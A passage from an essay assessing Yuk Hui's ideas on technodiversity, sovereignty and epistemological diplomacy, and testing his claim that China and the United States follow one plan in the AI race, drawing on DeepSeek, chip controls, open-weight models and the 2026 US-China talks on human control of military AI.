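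Zaitsev (2025), in *Machines, Spirits, and Planetary Futures*, asks why anyone should want diversity. He reads Hui as making a functional argument that technical systems tend to collapse when they become too uniform. But people will care about a system's resilience only if they already value the lives it supports.

Hui offers a better answer in his discussion of democracy, which he defines as self-determination. He distinguishes adapting to a technology from adopting it for one's own ends. Many programmers contributed to Android when it was an open-source project, but Google decides which applications stay and which phones can install the updates, and everyone else has to adapt. A community that could build or change its own systems would govern itself in a way that mere users cannot, so it has a reason to want technodiversity even if the uniform system never fails. Hui adds that democracy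 beyond the state could also be smaller than the state, belonging to a city, a town or a village.

### Diplomacy by scholars

The French sociologist Bruno Latour called for a new diplomacy to deal with the ecological crisis, and Hui responded with "epistemological diplomacy", an exchange between different ways of knowing and making. In 2020, Hui expected "knowledge producers and intellectuals" to start it. He expected little from professional diplomats, who represent national interests and, he says, are increasingly victims of social media. Universities would have to stop serving as "talent factories" and develop practices, from farming to manufacturing, that could transform industry. Blaustein quotes the book's closing words, which describe epistemological diplomacy as a programme for developing the three diversities under the guidance of reason and for carrying reason beyond territorial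 borders.

Hui leaves open who would pay for this, who would convene it, and what scholars should do when their governments forbid them to share their work. The institution he has in mind is also hard to identify, and advising a world government would be very different work from helping a village design its own network. Blaustein takes him to conclude that only a global government could counter the competition between states, but in the chapter on democracy Hui looks to cities and villages. Tan, who reviewed the book for the website of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*, reports that in the last chapter Hui considers Kōjin Karatani's scenario of states giving their military sovereignty to the United Nations.

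According to Tan, Hui also considers science and technology as a possible gift between nations. He takes this idea from the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who wanted states to close their borders to trade but stay connected through science. Even if nobody can refuse this gift, as Hui suggests, a state can withhold it, as shown by the American sanctions on microchips that he mentions in the notes to *Machine and Sovereignty*.

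De Boer finds the case for planetary thinking convincing but wants a politics of action as well as thought. He asks Hui to determine which relations to technology are reasonable and which are arbitrary. Hui's ideal, which he admits he has yet to work out, is Simondon's "mechanologist", a person who understands machines well enough to live with them as more than a user. The contrast between adopting and adapting partly answers de Boer, because it lets us ask of any system whether the people who depend on it can change its rules. It doesn't explain how they could get that power from a company or a state that wants to keep it.

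Zaitsev also asks how people with different technical cultures would still communicate and cooperate. Hui's general answer is that reason can unite them without making them the same. A more concrete answer comes from the web-standards workshop in his first book, where Chinese and Japanese participants showed a European programmer which relatives his family-tree model would handle badly. This was epistemological diplomacy on a small scale, and it was possible because a standards body had brought them together to discuss one shared system.

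### The power to refuse

A locality that wants its own technology must be able to keep out someone else's, so Hui needs some form of sovereignty even though he wants to go beyond the sovereign state. As de Boer explains, a community can leave the megamachine only through a sovereign act. But Hui also writes that sovereignty "is losing its power to intervene" as the megamachine grows.

Tan thinks the old problems of sovereignty remain, because Hui gives sovereignty both a "totalizing tendency" and a "power to shield off" outside forces. The objection depends on recursivity, Hui's term for a process that keeps returning to itself and is different each time. Hui hopes that recursive systems will stay open to accidents and to things they cannot calculate. Tan replies that they can just as easily absorb every accident, as a recommendation algorithm does when it treats a user's odd choice as more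 data. Tan also argues that giving sovereignty to the United Nations would not help, because the UN would use it within the same economy of power and borders. Tan prefers an idea from Jacques Derrida, of sovereignty as a loss that nobody can put to use.

Hui is aware of the danger. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he warns that predictive models exhaust what is possible by leaving out the improbable, and that greater autonomy only makes a technical system better at handling surprises. As a remedy, he proposes many small systems, with no single system containing them all. Tan quotes his image of fragments that join "through resonances but not through borders or doors". If one fragment absorbs everything inside it, the others are still outside. This is a fair reply as long as the fragments can protect themselves, but a sovereignty of pure loss would give them even less protection.

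At the end of his chapter on war, Hui asks whether a locality that develops its own technology must also develop weapons to avoid defeat. He recalls the Paris Commune, which the French army destroyed in 1871 with Prussian help. He answers that if people continue to think this way, they can imagine no future except self-destruction. He argues that since human beings can adopt technologies, they should also be able to renounce some, and he cites Kant's hope that trade could replace military competition.

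This is a good reason for everyone to disarm together, but it offers no protection to a community that disarms before its neighbours. Hui cannot rely much on trade either. He had already doubted Kant's hope in 2017, and in *Machine and Sovereignty* he says that territorial conflicts appear when trade is no longer a sufficient solution. In a note to that passage, he cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who remarked that the risk of atomic catastrophe would remain even if people destroyed every existing bomb. States that renounce a weapon therefore have to keep checking on one another, as they do for chemical weapons under a treaty with its own inspectors. Diplomats negotiated that treaty in the name of their national interests.

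## 2025 and 2026: DeepSeek, the AI race and the claim that both sides follow one plan

In February 2025, Hui wrote in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* that East and West have "the same plan, the same technology, and the same philosophy of history", all aimed at domination. This is a blunt reason for his low expectations of diplomats who defend national interests. If both sides want to dominate, understanding each other's cultures better will not reconcile them. Donald Trump had just returned to the White House when the essay appeared, with J. D. Vance as vice president. Hui describes Vance as closely tied to Thiel and Yarvin, two of the neoreactionaries from his 2017 essay.

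### Free trade changes sides

The 2025 essay begins with the end of thermodynamic ideology, the faith in open markets that Hui described in *Machine and Sovereignty*. According to this ideology, economic rights determine political rights such as freedom of speech. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard saw its triumph in the East Germans who crowded into West Berlin's shops when the Wall fell. For Hui, it peaked when China joined the World Trade Organization in the early 2000s, which created the illusion that China would follow the same path as the Soviet Union. Hui quotes no politician who believed this, but Bill Clinton came close in 2000, when he said that China was agreeing to import economic freedom and joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall.

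A quarter of a century later, China had become the defender of free trade. Hui explains this reversal by arguing that the growth of the world market first strengthened American power but then sent working-class jobs abroad, so voters turned back to the state to stop a process it had promoted. He thinks Trump, whom he likens to a con man, won because he understood this mood in time.

The reversal is real but less clear-cut than Hui suggests. Joe Biden, whom Hui describes as struggling to prolong the post–Cold War ideology, imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. China praises free trade but restricts its own exports when they give it leverage, as it did with seven rare earth elements in April 2025. Each government seems to want open markets where it is strong and controls where its rival is weak. This fits Hui's view that the two behave alike better than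 it fits his claim that they have swapped positions.

A year later, in *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge*, Hui (2026) described the situation more even-handedly. He writes that states now compete globally over microchips, rare earths and data centres, and defend themselves by cutting off flows of migrants, knowledge and technology. He argues that Schmitt's exception, once meant for emergencies, has become a regular institution.

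### Microchips and DeepSeek

In the 2025 essay, Hui says that states are grouping around technology as they grouped around nuclear arms in the Cold War. He mentions an alliance of countries that produce the most advanced microchips, and blocs that share communication systems and railways. Pax Silica, a later American initiative, fits this description well. It is a plan to organize AI development and technology supply chains around preferred partners and exclude rivals. The Spanish business school Esade describes it as a coordinated response to China's advances in AI and semiconductors.

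The comparison with nuclear arms works for the power to deny others something they need, but less well for relations inside the alliance. The United States could build its own bombs and protect allies that had none, but no country makes the most advanced chips alone. American companies design many of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A small ally in a chip alliance may therefore have considerable bargaining power.

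In one sentence, Hui says that the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model and the shock it caused in the West further support his observation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model works through a problem at length before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

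The shock supports the claim that technology has moved to the front of the rivalry, since investors and politicians treated a chatbot as news about national power. The evidence for the claim about blocs is mixed. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with capabilities reduced to comply with American export rules. The controls therefore shaped what DeepSeek's engineers did, but those engineers also depended on a product of the bloc that was trying to exclude them. DeepSeek then published R1's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which are much harder to stop at a border than chips because anyone can download them. Microsoft was offering R1 to its customers before the end of the month.

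Hui then asks whether Russia and China, in contesting imperial power, are "also becoming imperial powers". The question matters because a country can resist an empire with the same weapons without seeking an empire of its own. Hui calls the question critical but does not answer it. In the next paragraph, however, he writes that the United States has already entered into conflict with "developing imperial powers", which more or less assumes that the answer is yes. He had already applied the phrase "giving colonialism" to the Belt and Road Initiative in *Machine and Sovereignty*.

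### The East's unhappy consciousness

In 2017 Hui applied Hegel's unhappy consciousness only to the West, where the neoreactionaries resented a globalization that had stopped serving them. In 2025 he said that the East suffers from it too, in a different form. To become strong, Eastern countries had to take up the Western project of modernization, which dissolves their traditions, values and family-based social structure. To surpass the West, they now have to accelerate in every domain, and their success deepens their melancholy because it dissolves still more of what they hoped to protect.

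His symbols for this are high-speed trains and data centres. He says people once felt awe before nature and now feel it before giant infrastructure, while social media likes take the place of religious respect. Hui adds that the East copes by giving modernization a nationality, which creates the illusion that it is moving in the direction of history. He probably means "Chinese-style modernization", an official Communist Party slogan. He does mention another slogan, "rising East and declining West", and compares it to a satire by the political theorist Moritz Rudolph, in which Hegel's world spirit is a salmon. The salmon is born in the East, grows up in Greece, reaches adulthood in Prussia and swims home to spawn and die.

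This account explains how a government can celebrate national tradition while removing the conditions in which people lived by it. But Hui offers no evidence that many people in China feel unhappy about this. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reported a survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. If Hui replied that this enthusiasm is what he means by the "wow" factor, then both enthusiasm and gloom would count as signs of unhappy consciousness, and no survey could provide evidence against his claim.

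However, a country that modernizes to defend its way of life may lose it even if its citizens are cheerful. This contradiction is the more useful part of the argument because it gives China its own reason to want a different kind of technology, apart from any danger to the rest of the world.

### Do the two countries follow one plan?

Hui relies partly on two European philosophers to argue that both sides follow one plan. Jean-Luc Nancy wrote that the Far East is becoming the Far West. Schmitt wrote that the East had taken hold of Hegel's philosophy of history, just as it had taken hold of the atomic bomb, to unite the world according to its own plans. Hui thinks no one has seen this more clearly. But Schmitt was writing in 1952 about the communist bloc led by Moscow, and China did not test an atomic bomb until 1964, so his remark is poor evidence for what Chinese companies and officials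 want from AI today.

Hui gave a more concrete reason in his March 2025 interview with Romero Contreras. He said the present industrial agenda is to use machines to replace people, when it could be to give people the time and skill to develop their potential. This agenda has become the rules by which technology companies all over the world compete on quantity of data, efficiency and speed of computation.

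Hui doesn't distinguish between how engineers build AI systems, how companies release them and people use them, and what everyone involved thinks they are for, though one can check each of these separately.

The claim that both sides follow one plan is easiest to support when it concerns technical methods. DeepSeek and its American competitors all use versions of the transformer, a neural network design Google researchers published in 2017. They train their models to predict the next piece of text, then improve them by rewarding good answers. DeepSeek found several ways to make models cheaper to train and run. It published its methods, which would not seem culturally foreign to an American engineer, and engineers elsewhere could then adopt them.

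But a shared method is weak evidence of a shared plan, because two governments could use identical models for quite different purposes. Critiquing Hui's recent book *Kant Machine* in *The Thinking Machine*, Lee (2026) points out that engineers fix a model's architecture, its way of dividing up text and its measure of error before training begins. Companies and governments then decide what the system is to do. Lee thinks this institutional power to set objectives is the central issue.

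The two countries do differ in how AI models are released and used. Chinese companies regularly publish their models' weights, so programmers in either country can modify them in ways that OpenAI doesn't permit with its best models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, some months behind the strongest American models, which are closed. China also requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's own service avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and users in China cannot ask chatbots some things that users in the United States can.

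Openness should matter by Hui's own standards, because he distinguishes people who adopt a technology for their own ends from people who merely adapt to it. In the conversation with Romero Contreras, he also said that Twitter grew out of a prototype that activists used to keep each other informed, and that it is now Elon Musk's toy. If a new owner and purpose can change software that much, a village cooperative that retrains a Chinese model might have a different technology from the one the company released.

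American companies have released open models too, so the openness is not a national trait. Meta published weights long before R1, OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged others to do the same. Giving a model away is also a good way for a company that is behind to win users. People still need computers to run the published weights. ICI Berlin's *intelligence and technodiversity* describes AI as the business of a few companies in a few places, and says that projects for a more diverse AI run into material limits.

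The third level matters most to Hui, and his evidence for it is much better for the United States than for China. In the 2026 essay he discusses Thiel and Alex Karp, co-founders of the data company Palantir, who argue that the West can save itself only by recovering its lost belief in progress and building technology for the nation-state. Hui says that this "progress" means domination, whereas for Kant progress could only be moral. The White House plan, *Winning the Race*, is almost as direct and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

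Chinese documents are less blunt. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 mostly promotes the use of AI in industry, science, public services and consumer goods, with a target of more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. China also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in 2025. One could argue from this that American leaders want to be first to have the most powerful system, while Chinese leaders want useful systems to be adopted everywhere.

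If this is right, it weakens the idea of a single race, since a country that mainly wants AI in its factories can accept being a few months behind. But the contrast is far from complete. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and the American plan also has measures to spread AI through the economy. Hui would probably reject the contrast anyway, because installing AI in factories to replace workers faster follows the agenda he described to Romero Contreras.

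The word "domination" is also difficult to apply because a plan to dominate and a plan to avoid being dominated can look much the same from the outside for years. If China builds advanced AI because it fears American control, and the United States builds it to keep its lead, they will buy similar chips and hire similar engineers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) reports a recent interview in which Hui points out that Silicon Valley and China both accelerated their AI ambitions in 2017, the year of Putin's remark about ruling the world. Hui compares this to the hubris that Bergson warned against in 1914, but the shared timing could equally come from fear.

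### What would count as a real difference

Hui told Romero Contreras that alternative AI would involve new ways of using people's data, new recommendation systems, new forms of interaction and a new industrial agenda. He was not asking for a return to traditional crafts such as weaving or dyeing, which he said would be worse than Luddism. Romero Contreras had asked whether the market would turn technodiversity into a wider choice of products. Hui replied that it was cynical to believe capitalism can absorb everything, and that people can invent and use technologies in directions other than Silicon Valley's.

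These answers suggest what evidence would disprove the claim. Suppose China funded AI systems for hospitals and judged them by how much the nurses learned, and kept doing so even when American hospitals treated more patients per hour with fewer staff. China would then be accepting a competitive disadvantage for the sake of a different purpose. A few pilot projects wouldn't be enough, but a policy that lasted for years under competitive pressure would show that the two countries no longer followed one plan.

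Food delivery offers a smaller test based on facts. In 2021, Chinese regulators told delivery platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and to relax delivery times. They chose to give up some speed for the riders' sake. But Human x AI's *Yuk Hui and the Architecture of Algorithmic Control* (2026) describes a May 2026 interview with El País in which Hui said that the estimated time for a delivery within three kilometres gets shorter every year. If that holds for China after 2021, the rule put some limits on the platforms without changing their purpose. If times there stopped falling, Hui should count it as at least a small difference between the two sides.

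Hui might refuse and say that any rule a government adds to a platform still belongs to the same technology. But if he treats every difference as a variation within one framework, his claim of sameness can't be shown false, and we learn nothing from it about China or the United States. His statement that East and West are "no longer distinguishable" is too strong in any case, because the two countries handle censorship and the release of models so differently. A more modest version holds up well: the leading companies and both governments measure success in AI largely by the same things, and neither side has yet given up much of that success for another purpose.

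Lee also warns that appeals to national or cultural values risk treating divided communities as if they were homogeneous. This warning applies to both versions. In an interview that Erasmus University Rotterdam summarizes, Hui similarly objects that norms differ even within one country. Yet in his 2025 essay he attributes a single plan and a single state of mind to "the East".

### The talks of 2026

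In the same essay, Hui calls it an illusion to hope, as many intellectuals do, that the great powers will sit down together, listen to one another and end up cooperating. Three months before he published the essay, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

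Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

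The two powers did hold talks, so Hui was too quick to dismiss that expectation as an illusion. Whether they will collaborate is still open. His reason for doubt holds up better than his prediction. He said that neither culture nor understanding was at stake in the struggle, and the talks were not about either. Two governments that both fear an accident can agree on a way to call each other without liking or understanding each other any better. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Cold War went on for more than a quarter of a century.

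*Kant Machine* (2026) leaves more room for such talks than the essay did. According to Roome's *Book Review* (2026), Hui considers in one chapter, "Peace Machine", whether computing platforms could produce a lasting world order. He answers that they could not, because no algorithm can settle a conflict between rival universal claims. He concludes with Kant that "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable". In Lee's account, Hui sees peace as a process that people must keep returning to through negotiation, law, trade, hospitality and federations of states, and that no superintelligence could calculate from above. Lee finds this persuasive but notes that the "algorithm" of peace is only a philosophical diagram, with no rule for getting from one step to the next. If peace grows out of repeated negotiation, a dialogue between Washington and Beijing is a small part of it, even when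 both sides come for selfish reasons.

None of this would amount to technodiversity. A guardrail limits what a system may do without changing its purpose. An officer who must approve every target an AI system selects is still using the same weapon, and two companies can obey the same safety rule while competing over data, efficiency and speed. Hui told El País that "regulating or deregulating is a false dilemma" because both accept the existing technology as their starting point. According to Human x AI, he also said that regulation was important but not enough, and that people needed to develop alternatives, such as different social networks and technology that helps local communities in their work.

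Guardrails could still make those alternatives safer to try. A country that trusts its rival to respect a limit on military AI risks less by putting money and talent into something other than keeping up. That trust would require a written agreement and a way to verify compliance, and Bessent's account of a conversation in Shenzhen includes neither.
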